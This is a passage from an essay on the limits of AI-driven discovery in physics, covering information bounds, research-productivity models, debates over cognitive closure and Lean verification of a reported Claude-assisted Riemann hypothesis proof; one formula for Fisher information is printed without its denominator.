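Real gains have usually been smaller. *Machine learning at the energy and intensity frontiers of particle physics* (Radovic, Williams and colleagues, 2018) compares the sensitivity, in standard deviations, of five Higgs boson measurements with and without machine learning.

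| Higgs decay | Experiment and years | Without machine learning | With machine learning | Extra data needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photons | CMS, 2011–2012 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 51% |
| Two tau particles | ATLAS, 2011–2012 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 85% |
| Two bottom quarks | ATLAS, 2011–2012 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 73% |
| Two bottom quarks | ATLAS, 2015–2016 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 15% |
| Two bottom quarks | CMS, 2011–2012 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 125% |

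The last column follows from the square-root rule. Going from 1.4 to 2.1 multiplies the sensitivity by 1.5, which would otherwise take 1.5² = 2.25 times the data, or 125 percent more.

Some searches gain much more from machine learning. LHCb, another LHC experiment, searched its 2016 data for a "dark photon", a hypothetical relative of the photon that would interact with dark matter. According to Radovic and colleagues, matching that search's sensitivity without machine learning would have taken ten years of data. How much a classifier helps depends on how different the signal looks from the background and how well physicists could already tell them apart.

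### The most that any analysis can extract

Statisticians have a measure of how much a set of data can reveal about an unknown number. It is called Fisher information, and it is large when a small change in the number would noticeably change which data are likely. The Cramér–Rao bound then limits the precision of any estimate whose errors average out to zero:

variance of the estimate ≥ 1 / (Fisher information)

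If a thermometer's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, 100 independent readings can fix the temperature to within about a tenth of a degree. A superintelligence could do no better from those readings alone. To improve on that, it would need outside information, such as how the room's heating works.

In the particle search, the unknown number is the strength of the signal. For a faint signal, the Fisher information is the sum over groups of events of

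(signal in the group)² /

With all the events in one group, this comes to 10²/100 = 1. The classifier makes two groups, one with 10 signal and 4 background events and the other with 96 background events and no signal. The total is then 10²/4 + 0²/96 = 25, a 25-fold gain from the same collisions. Finer sorting can raise the total further until every event in a group has the same odds of being signal, after which no classifier can improve it.

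Physicists have tried to find out how close their classifiers are to this ceiling. Nobody can calculate the exact probabilities for real jets, so *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2024) describes a test on synthetic jets from a generative model, a network that produces realistic examples with known probabilities. The best classifiers fell well short of the ceiling at identifying jets produced by top quarks.

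A year later, *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2025) reported a test with a different kind of generative model. This time the best classifiers came within a factor of two of the ceiling. Koller and Reyes-González (2026), in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, found that the gap also depends on the particle and is much smaller for jets from W and Z bosons, and from Higgs bosons that decay into gluons. Nobody yet knows which generative model represents real jets better, so AI systems may have a lot or very little left to gain from top-quark jets.

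Cosmologists face a ceiling that they can calculate exactly. They describe the oldest light in the Universe by splitting its faint hot and cold patches into patterns of different sizes, labelled by the multipole l, with the broadest patterns at small l. Theories of the early Universe don't predict the individual patches. They predict the average squared strength of the patterns at each l, as a theory of dice predicts averages but not the next throw. Our sky has only 2l + 1 independent patterns at each l, so the average is uncertain by a fraction

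√(2 / (2l + 1))

This uncertainty, called cosmic variance, is 63 percent at l = 2, 31 percent at l = 10 and 3 percent at l = 1,000, even with a perfect telescope and analysis. Measurements at l = 2 are well below the standard prediction, but with only five patterns to average, nobody can tell whether the difference is due to chance or a flaw in the prediction.

Such a bound applies only to the data it assumes. Cosmologists have proposed measuring light that has scattered off gas in distant clusters of galaxies, because it carries some information about how the sky looks from there. This new measurement would be very difficult, but it would add information that we could not get by reanalyzing our own sky.

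Chaos sets another limit. In a chaotic system, such as the weather or three stars orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* accepts that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed, but argues that it could not recover the detail that chaos has made unpredictable.

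### When several theories fit everything

Even perfect measurements may leave more than one theory standing. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it can be permanent or temporary.

If two theories agree about every possible experiment, no amount of data can ever show which is correct. In one version of quantum mechanics, the world constantly branches into many, while in another, particles follow definite paths guided by a wave. The two make identical predictions for ordinary quantum experiments. An AI system might prefer one because it is simpler or easier to work with, but no instrument could show that the preference was correct.

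Temporary underdetermination is the usual situation in quantum gravity, where theories differ mainly in conditions that nobody can create. Most physicists expect the differences to become large near the Planck energy, which follows from the speed of light c, the strength of gravity G and Planck's constant ħ:

E = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

The LHC collides protons at about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV, which is below the Planck energy by a factor of roughly 10¹⁵. An effect that grows in proportion to energy would therefore be about 10¹⁵ times weaker at the LHC than at the Planck energy, and one that grows with the square of energy would be about 10³⁰ times weaker. A collider ring built with today's magnets would need a circumference of more than 2,500 light years to reach the Planck energy.

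Astronomical observations can sometimes replace experiments that would need an impossibly large collider. In some theories, very energetic light travels slightly slower than ordinary light, by a fraction equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy. For a photon of 10 GeV, that fraction is less than 10⁻¹⁸, but over a journey of five billion years the delay is about a tenth of a second, which a telescope can measure. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope detected a suitable gamma-ray burst with no such delay, which counted against the simplest of these theories. Someone had to realise that a distant explosion could be used for this test, and an AI system might be good at finding more such substitutes.

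Without observations to test theories against, a theorist can only add to the list of candidates. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) quotes Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, as saying that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not be the one that nature chose. In mathematics, a computer can establish that a theorem is true by checking its proof line by line, but a consistent theory of quantum gravity would pass the equivalent check and might still be false.

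### How much more intelligence would help

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and what else limits progress on it. He borrows the idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei applies this to particle physics, where physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

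The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns this idea into a model. Research consists of many tasks, and slow ones hold back the rest. In the model's main example, speeding up some tasks without limit, while leaving the others as they are, multiplies the rate of progress by

1 / (share of spending on the unimproved tasks)²

About a third of research spending goes on things other than people. If AI did half of those non-human tasks and became infinitely productive at them, five-sixths of spending would be unaffected, and progress would be only 1.44 times faster. If AI automated 90 percent of human tasks and every machine task became infinitely productive, progress could be up to 225 times faster.

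That last figure assumes infinitely productive telescopes and accelerators as well as infinitely capable minds. If half of the non-human tasks depend on apparatus that AI doesn't improve, the same formula gives about 18. In a field where such apparatus takes half the budget, automating everything else perfectly would give a factor of 4. According to Jones, particle physics may speed up only modestly, while progress in pure mathematics could multiply enormously.

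The best reply to the pessimistic view is that the model takes the list of tasks as given, but an AI system might find an experiment that makes the expensive apparatus unnecessary or gets far more out of it. *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (Leong, 2026) describes AI-generated layouts that outperform conventional human designs, as Urania's gravitational-wave detectors do in simulation. A better detector is still subject to the Cramér–Rao bound, but it produces data that contain more information.

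Amodei similarly argues that, over longer periods, intelligence can build tools that collect new data, so a shortage of data that looks fixed today may not last. His essay gives the example of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. How much time AI would save in particle physics depends on whether the delay is in thinking of the experiment or in building it.

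Old data may also contain more than people have noticed, and the history of general relativity gives this view some support. Le Verrier reported Mercury's drift in 1859, five years after Bernhard Riemann had presented the geometry Einstein would later need, but Einstein did not explain the drift until 1915. Although he also drew on ideas about light and motion from the decades in between, better reasoners might well have needed less than 56 years.

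More recently, AI systems have extracted a new measurement from ALEPH data that were at least 25 years old, and found hundreds of new objects in Hubble's archive. Pellegrino Piantadosi, who helped to recover the known particle families by machine, told WAM that such methods could find particles and patterns "that humans may have missed". But none of this work has revealed a new law, so there is still little evidence that archives contain any. The LHC's archive also lacks the data that the trigger discarded.

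### Forecasts of new physics

Elon Musk made a testable forecast at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, saying that Grok "might discover new physics next year, and within two years, I'd say almost certainly" (Israel Hayom, 2025). Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* took the first part to mean the end of 2026. TIME (2025) quotes Musk as conceding that Grok had not yet discovered new physics, but calling such a discovery "just a matter of time".

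As of early December 2026, Grok was not publicly known to have discovered new physics, and the first part of Musk's forecast had less than a month left to run. Musk had said only that Grok "might" succeed in that period, so a failure to do so would not prove the forecast wrong. The second part, which he called almost certain, runs until July 2027.

Whether AI will discover new physics depends partly on what counts as new physics. In a loose sense, it is any physical behaviour that people didn't know about, and AI has already helped to find some. Geekweek's *AI zmienia fizykę. Odkryła nieznane wcześniej siły w plazmowym pyle* describes work at Emory University in Atlanta on dusty plasma, a mixture of charged gas and dust grains that is common in space. Physicists filmed the grains in three dimensions and trained a neural network on their paths. The network captured the forces between the grains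 with an R² of about 0.99.

Under those forces, one grain can push on another differently from how the other pushes back. This doesn't break Newton's laws, because the surrounding plasma also takes part in the exchange. The physicists also found that a grain's electric charge is not proportional to its size, as earlier theory had assumed. They could trust the network partly because they had built known symmetries into it, and because two separate ways of calculating the grains' masses from its results agreed. The program runs on an ordinary computer. It succeeded using new measurements of a system that physicists could film as often as they liked.

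Particle physicists usually reserve the term "new physics" for a particle or force that the Standard Model doesn't include. No AI system has found one, and the anomaly searches at the LHC have found none so far. A language model like Grok could already propose such a particle, but confirming it would take an experiment, and a new collider could not be ready by July 2027.

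## Whether some physics is beyond human minds

A shortage of data limits both people and machines, but human minds may also have a limit that machines don't share. If so, an AI system could use the same measurements physicists have to find a theory that no physicist could ever understand. The idea of such a limit is much older than AI, and arguments for it usually start with what animals can't understand.

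### Closure, problems and mysteries

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn introduced the term cognitive closure for cases where a mind's ways of forming concepts can't extend to an understanding of some theory. Closure is a limit of the mind and doesn't affect what exists in the world. For example, electrons are real even though monkeys can't form the concept of one.

McGinn describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what its senses have shown it. It could never think of an atom, so it could not understand any theory that explains things by atoms. It could still notice that ice melts and wonder why. He believes people are in the same position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that they can't find the link by looking inward, which reveals only their experiences, or by examining the brain, which reveals only its physical features.

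McGinn's 1989 argument is about consciousness rather than physics. He thinks John Locke, who despaired of a true science of matter in the seventeenth century, has probably turned out to be wrong, and in a footnote he suggests that the stranger parts of cosmology and quantum theory may lie just within human reach. By the time of *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014), he was considering the much wider possibility that nothing in nature is fully intelligible to us. The 1989 argument doesn't support that possibility, because it depends on features peculiar to consciousness.

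The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls the existence of mysteries a truism of biology. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also stop them growing wings, and he expects minds to be limited in the same way. Rats, for example, never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, because they lack the concept. His argument makes it very likely that human minds have limits, but it doesn't show whether any physics lies beyond them.

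Chomsky's historical argument bears more directly on physics. For Galileo and Descartes, understanding something meant describing it as a machine that a craftsman could build, with parts that push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space with nothing pushing, which Newton called an absurdity. Chomsky's *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) argues that physicists never solved this problem but got used to it, and that they gave up on making the world intelligible and settled for theories they could understand.

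General relativity later removed the action at a distance that Newton found absurd. In this theory, changes in the curvature of space and time spread from place to place at the speed of light. Physicists arrived at it 228 years after Newton published, using concepts that neither he nor his critics had. Galileo's standard remains unmet, because nobody could build curved space-time in a workshop. But people can now say why Mercury's orbit drifts and what a clock would do near a black hole, and that is physical understanding even without a mechanical model.

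In *On the Future* (2018), the astronomer Martin Rees suggests that a unified theory of physics might need more than human brains. A machine might work through mathematics too hard for people and arrive at the right masses for the known particles. Physicists would then have good reason to believe the theory without ever understanding why it was true.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist Wolpert (2022) takes the doubt further by wondering whether there are ways of thinking as far beyond questions and answers as those are beyond a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. The limited mind McGinn describes can at least ask why ice melts, but a paramecium has no notion of a question. Evolution gives little reason to expect that our minds can grasp all of physics, since brains use a lot of energy and our ancestors could survive without quantum mechanics.

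Wolpert also points out that all human mathematics and science consists of finite strings of symbols, much like sentences. Either reality fits this format, or people notice only the parts that do. If this format limits what physics people can understand, it limits today's AI systems too, because digital computers also work on finite strings of symbols.

### Cats, chess and parameter counts

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who thinks readable summaries miss what makes networks powerful, bases a forecast on the comparison with animals. He places all minds on one scale. A honeybee has about a billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while a cat has about 10 trillion and a person about 100 trillion. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had 540 billion parameters, which play a roughly similar role to synapses, so it ranked well below a cat on this scale.

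The largest AI models had been growing about tenfold a year, while our ancestors' brains took ten million years to triple in size. In 2022 Schwartz therefore expected models to reach the human level within a few years and surpass it by the end of the decade. He sees no more reason to expect such machines to explain their physics to us than to expect us to teach calculus to a cat. They might rely on concepts more powerful than symmetry that no person could appreciate.

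He made the case again in March 2026, at the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit in Denver. Chua (*Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, 2026) reports that he again used the number of parameters as a proxy for intelligence and predicted that language models would surpass people within five years. He suggested that a theory of everything may be as far beyond people as chess is beyond cats.

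Parameter counts fail as a measure of intelligence even on Schwartz's own figures. PaLM ranked below a cat, yet Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific text, answered many college-level science questions and showed its working. Very small models don't fit the scale either. A honeybee has more than a hundred synapses for every parameter in a seven-million-parameter network, yet Jedlička (2026) notes in *Quo Vadis?* that networks of about that size were competitive in a 2025 contest of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule.

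The growth didn't continue at that pace either. At tenfold a year, the largest models would have had nearly a quadrillion parameters by the summer of 2025. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, one of the largest open models of that summer, had one trillion. It was far more capable than PaLM with less than twice the parameters, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than size, such as better training. Similarly, people 40,000 years ago had no physics, though their brains were much the same as those of people now.

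These problems damage the measure more than the conclusion, since machines could still pull far ahead of people on some better scale. But the cat probably can't play chess because it has no language in which anyone could tell it the rules, not because it has a tenth of our synapses. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor suggests that people might fail at a problem either because they are not smart enough or because they are smart in the wrong way. Schwartz's scale measures at most how smart a mind is, but the cat seems to have the wrong kind of mind for chess.

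Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, answered Schwartz in the same session. Chua quotes him as saying that asking good questions is the essence of physics and is so far "100% our domain". Ginsberg thinks language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while the best physicists give a different one.

The claim about consensus no longer holds up well, since GPT-6 Astra has corrected experts' official answers to physics problems. The claim about questions may be right for now, but it doesn't rebut Schwartz's point. A mind like the one McGinn imagines can ask why ice melts without being able to understand the answer. People could likewise keep asking the best questions in physics without understanding any of the answers. They may not keep even that role, since Ginsberg and Schwartz both predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the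 next decade.

### From running a program to grasping a theory

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He therefore thinks no other mind could understand things that we can't, the way we understand things that cats can't. He compares people to computers. The earliest calculating machines each did one kind of task. But a machine that can combine a few basic operations in any order can run every program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Better machines differ only in speed and memory.

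Deutsch believes that human thought has made the same jump. If so, a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology. The idea goes back at least to Descartes, who called reason a universal instrument, unlike an animal's organs, which need a special adaptation for each action. Chomsky quotes this remark but sets it aside.

People are certainly universal in the computer scientist's sense, because a person with unlimited paper can execute any algorithm. When Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, his model was a clerk following rules with pencil and paper. But a person can execute an algorithm without understanding why it gives the result it does. The language model PaLM performs roughly a trillion multiplications and additions to produce one word. A clerk who did one every ten seconds would need more than 300,000 years, and even a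 much faster clerk would finish without knowing why the calculation produced that word. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 when he imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for the characters, without understanding a word.

Deutsch answers that if understanding is a computation, a universal brain could run the machine's understanding directly, in its own thoughts, instead of copying out the steps on paper. However, universality guarantees only that a computer can run any program that fits in its memory. Paper gives a person more storage, but it doesn't enlarge working memory, which people use to see how the parts of an argument fit together and which in most people holds only a handful of separate items.

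Physicists cope by packing many steps into a single idea. After enough practice, "energy is conserved" takes up one place in the mind instead of fifty. So Deutsch must also assume that every true explanation breaks down into pieces small enough for a person to hold, with equally manageable connections between them. The history of physics supports this assumption quite well, but the theory of computation doesn't prove it.

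*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes McGinn's conjecture that people understand things only by analysing them into basic elements that combine according to laws. If so, we couldn't understand a theory that nobody could analyse this way. Quantum entanglement can be analysed into such elements, even though two entangled photons have a joint state and neither has a complete state of its own. Physicists write the joint state as a combination of simple terms that a student can learn, as they did for the photons in the Nanjing experiment. Entanglement therefore counts against the idea that strange physics must be beyond human understanding, though it can't rule out stranger physics that we couldn't understand.

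### Short laws and long consequences

How well a theory divides into pieces depends partly on its length. The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion digits of π have a very short description because a few lines of code can generate them. A law of nature shortens the description of measurements in the same way. Kepler's third law lets us calculate how long each planet takes to orbit the Sun from the size of its orbit, so we don't need to list those times separately.

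Write K for description length, and suppose that a computer can work out the answer x to a question q from a law L. Then

K(x) ≤ K(L) + K(q) + c

where c is a small constant that covers the instruction "apply the law to the question". The answer might fill a library when written out, but it can't have a long description if the law and the question are short. What it may lack is a short derivation. The program can be brief and still take longer than the age of the Universe to run.

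Quantum mechanics is an extreme example. The Schrödinger equation fits on one line, but writing out the general state of n particles, each with two possible settings, takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable Universe. No person could follow such a state in full, and no computer could store it. People can still understand the law and see many of its typical consequences without calculating, which is what de Regt's test requires.

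The other extreme is a world with no short description. There are 2ⁿ possible records of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one record in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. If the measurements of some world formed a typical record, the shortest account of them would be barely shorter than the list itself. No one could understand such a world, because there would be nothing to understand. A superintelligence could memorise the list, but it could not explain any entry or do better than guess the next one.

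A machine might understand physics that a person couldn't if the law were much shorter than the data it explained but still too long for a human mind. Suppose the shortest complete law of matter took a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. Someone who read 25 characters a second and never slept would need almost 160 years to read it once. People could share the reading, but that would help only if the law divided into parts that made sense separately. This limit would be a practical one, since a person with a longer life and a better memory might overcome it.

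The known laws of physics are far shorter than that. The equations of the Standard Model fit on a page or two, with a couple of dozen constants that physicists have to measure. This may be partly because people couldn't have found longer laws, as a follower of Wolpert could argue. But if a very long law were at work everywhere, the short ones would keep failing by amounts that nobody could account for. Instead, theory and experiment agree on the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion. A long law would have to operate where physicists have measured little, perhaps in dark matter or at the energies of quantum gravity, or else in systems with many interacting parts.

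Machines also have limits. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert proved that no physical device can predict everything about a universe that contains it, whatever the laws of that universe are. For example, if a device that can say only yes or no is asked whether its answer to that question will be "no", either answer is wrong. Fodor held that every finite mind has a structure that rules out some thoughts, and an AI system is a finite mind. The thoughts ruled out for machines needn't all be ruled out for people, so people could grasp some physics that some AI systems never do.

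### Tools, notation and other people

Boudry and colleagues object that the arguments from animals usually consider one brain working alone, which is not how anyone does physics. Film records X-rays that people can't see, writing adds to memory, mathematics makes long chains of reasoning manageable, and large groups divide up the work. Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues think the scientific community does.

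They also distinguish having a correct theory from having an intuitive feel for it, and accuse McGinn and Chomsky of confusing the two. Hardly anyone would claim to picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, yet mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, and can work out the shadow it would cast in three dimensions. Failing to picture something is therefore weak evidence that we can't understand it scientifically.

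A feel for a theory can also come later. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be fixed, sounds like a peculiarity of the quantum world. Most of it holds for any wave. A ripple confined to a small stretch of water can't have one exact wavelength, because it takes a mixture of wavelengths to cancel out everywhere else. If Δx is the width of the ripple and Δk is its spread in wavenumber (2π divided by the wavelength), then

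Δx Δk ≥ ½

Quantum mechanics adds that a particle's momentum is p = ħk, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (Planck's constant divided by 2π), and this gives the famous version:

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2

A student who has watched ripples already understands part of the idea of a quantum wave. Boudry and colleagues report that experienced physicists can often roughly predict the result of a quantum calculation before doing it, while beginners can only trust the mathematics.

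The best argument from optimists about human understanding is a thought experiment in which visitors from space study people 40,000 years ago. The visitors note that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. They conclude that people will never understand curved space-time or quantum states unless their biology changes. The visitors would have been wrong, and pessimists now use much the same argument.

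If human understanding has a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to be gradual, with each advance taking more effort than the last but none being impossible. Some physics would then be beyond human grasp in practice but not in principle. The AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors are consistent with this so far. Physicists have explained the few designs they spent months on and left most of the others unexplained.

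Tools and teamwork are a weaker reason to think humans can grasp all of physics once AI systems join the team. If a community understands whatever its members and tools understand between them, then a community that owns an AI system understands everything the system does. Nothing the system understood could be beyond human grasp, but only because of how understanding was defined. The claim that humans understand a theory is meaningful only if some person understands each part and people understand how the parts fit together. Particle physicists can meet this condition for the Higgs boson, but they couldn't meet it for a theory whose central idea existed only inside a neural network.

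Wolpert also questions whether tools have given people new kinds of mental ability or only more of the kinds they already had. The case of curved space-time suggests that this may not matter much. If adding to old abilities was enough to get people from counting to Einstein's equations, it may be enough to get them a good deal further, though nobody knows how far.

### Teaching as a test

Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine that truly understands something can always teach it to a person. They propose a test of understanding in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately, in a variety of situations. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding.

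Schwartz replies that teaching between people is a poor guide, because even a child and a Nobel laureate have practically the same brain. The old saying that physicists don't understand an idea unless they can explain it to a child therefore doesn't cover the harder case of a pupil who perceives the world in an altogether different way.

People understand calculus even though no one can teach it to a cat, so understanding a theory does not require being able to teach it to every pupil. A lesson may fail because of the teacher, the pupil or the theory. Krenn and colleagues can blame the teacher only by assuming that human experts can learn anything, which Deutsch and Schwartz disagree about. A successful lesson is more informative. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples, which showed that humans can grasp at least those ideas.

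Krenn and colleagues note in a footnote that the student and the referee could in principle also be machines, which offers a way to separate these cases. Suppose that one AI system taught its theory to a second, unrelated system, which could then answer questions it couldn't answer before. This would show that the theory could be taught and that the first system could teach it. If people still learned nothing from the same system after years of trying, the problem would more likely be with the human students.

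### What each side would have to show

Boudry and colleagues argue that pessimists should have to show, for each supposed mystery, that no possible combination of tools would bring people any closer to solving it. Nobody could meet this demand, since nobody can list the tools of the future. The paper's objection to McGinn is more convincing. To declare the answer to a problem permanently beyond us, he would have to know a good deal about that answer, and on his own view he can't.

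AI could remove this obstacle. A machine might have a theory that people don't, and researchers could then compare the theory with people's attempts to learn it. Researchers have no such case to study yet. In August 2026 Jedlička found that AI systems had solved many well-defined problems but had not made a discovery that changed a science as deeply as the greatest past discoveries did. He expects that human limits could make it hard to judge such a discovery, which might look like nonsense at first.

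The optimists would need an example of a law of nature that an AI system discovered and that physicists couldn't follow at first but later understood well enough to use without the machine. The detector designs that people have explained and the lessons they learned from AlphaZero don't qualify, because people already knew the equations of optics and the rules of chess. Even many such laws wouldn't prove Deutsch's claim, which covers every possible explanation. Proving it would require showing that every explanation can be divided into parts small enough for a person to understand.

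To make the case that some physics is beyond human minds, pessimists would need a theory that one AI system can teach to another and that makes correct predictions well outside the data it came from, so that it is more than a summary of those data. People would then have to fail to learn it. If physicists' scores on what-if questions rose slowly with each year of teaching, the theory would be hard for them but not out of reach. If the scores stayed at the level of guesswork despite new notations, better teachers and a generation of students who had grown up with the theory, the more likely explanation would be cognitive closure, meaning that human minds are unable to understand it.

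People still could not be certain that some physics was beyond them, because the next notation might make it understandable. Researchers can be confident about the limits of rats because they know which concept the rats are missing, but people could not identify their own missing concept in the same way. The machine might have a name for it, but people would not understand the name.

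## Checking a finding that no one understands

People might be able to check a theory that nobody understands. On 20 November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of computer code, and specialists certified it the next day. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who says the proof is very likely correct but that no human understands it yet.

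### What a proof checker guarantees

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x. A smooth formula called li(x) estimates this number well, and the hypothesis implies that for every x above 2,657

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

For example, there are 455,052,511 primes up to ten billion. The estimate is about 3,100 too high, and the bound allows an error of about 92,000. Until November, mathematicians who used this bound had to add "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". They can now drop the condition, even if they haven't looked at the proof.

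Few people will read all 17 million lines of the first version of the Alpöge/Claude proof. At ten seconds a line, that would take about 47,000 hours, or 24 working years. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both. A determined person could read the shorter version in about 210 hours at the same pace, or five to six weeks of work. But understanding why the whole argument works is much harder than reading each line.

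The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a short program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. If earlier lines have established "P" and "if P then Q", the kernel accepts "Q", regardless of who wrote the step or why.

The checker guarantees only that the theorem, exactly as written in Lean, follows from Lean's axioms. This assumes that the checker has no relevant bug and that the axioms don't contradict one another. So people still had to examine the checker, the axioms and the wording of the theorem.

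People could test a proof checker by running other checkers on the same proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran two independently written programs on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. One accepted it in about 28 minutes and the other, con-leche, in just over three. A bug in one program is unlikely to appear in another that different people wrote in a different language. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. The specialists ran their checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

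Sutherland also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in the hypothesis itself as an assumption. That left the wording. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which adds up 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum is finite and extends the result to other complex numbers. The formal statement came from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe, well before anyone had a proof. In ordinary notation, it reads:

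for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

(ζ is infinite at 1, but Lean's library gives every function some value everywhere, which is why the last exclusion is needed.) A small slip in the statement could have made the theorem worthless. If it had covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1, the proof would have been valid but easy, because ζ has no such zeros. So to know what Claude and Alpöge had proved, people needed to understand one sentence and the definitions behind it, which mathematicians already used.

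Alpöge admits to presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and now wants to put it into a form that people can read. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Rubinstein had posted a draft guide to the methods by 22 November. The proof was beyond human grasp in practice when it appeared, but may not be for long.

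### Why nature can't be proved

Before the proof, computers had located more than 12 trillion of the zeros that the hypothesis covers, and every one had a real part of ½. Mathematicians were right not to count this as proof, because a pattern can hold in every case checked and still fail later. For example, li(x), an estimate of the number of primes up to x, is larger than the actual number, π(x), wherever anyone has counted the primes. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that this pattern fails infinitely often, and the first failure is probably near 10³¹⁶.

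Physicists can never prove a theory the way mathematicians prove a theorem. Even if trillions of measurements agree with the theory, it could fail in cases nobody has measured, and physicists have no axioms from which to derive how nature must behave.

Proof can still settle what a theory implies. If light falls as matter does, Newton's theory predicts that the Sun bends starlight passing its edge by about 0.87 arcseconds, half of what general relativity predicts. A proof checker would accept both derivations. Astronomers had to photograph stars during the 1919 eclipse to find out which figure was closer. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives general relativity's prediction of this bending more weight than Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had already known about the anomaly in that orbit for decades.

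Translating between mathematics and physics adds another risk. OpenAI produced 1,147 pages of AI-written material on quantum field theories and described part of it as a rigorous existence proof of "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, objects that this part has no Higgs field and no account of how the theory's symmetries break, so it can't be a version of the Standard Model. If he is right, the description is false even if every line of the proof is valid. The reviewers spent most of their effort checking whether the Lean statements matched the claims in ordinary language, which no proof checker can decide.

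Lean is more useful to physicists when the problem is mathematical. Another of Woit's posts, *AI and Chiral Fermions*, describes a 123-page paper by the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig. Physicists often make quantum field theories precise by replacing space-time with a grid, but for fifty years they have had trouble doing this for the weak nuclear force. Craig proposed a way to extend a partial solution from 1998. GPT-6 Astra led the proof and tested it, partly in Lean.

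### Three calculations by physicists and AI

How well people can check an AI system's physics depends on what they already have to compare it with. In early 2026 four physicists were trying to calculate an amplitude for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. An amplitude is a complex number whose squared size gives the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide. Textbooks gave this amplitude as zero when exactly one gluon spins the opposite way from all the others. The physicists had found that the usual argument for this fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, but their results quickly became more complicated as they added gluons.

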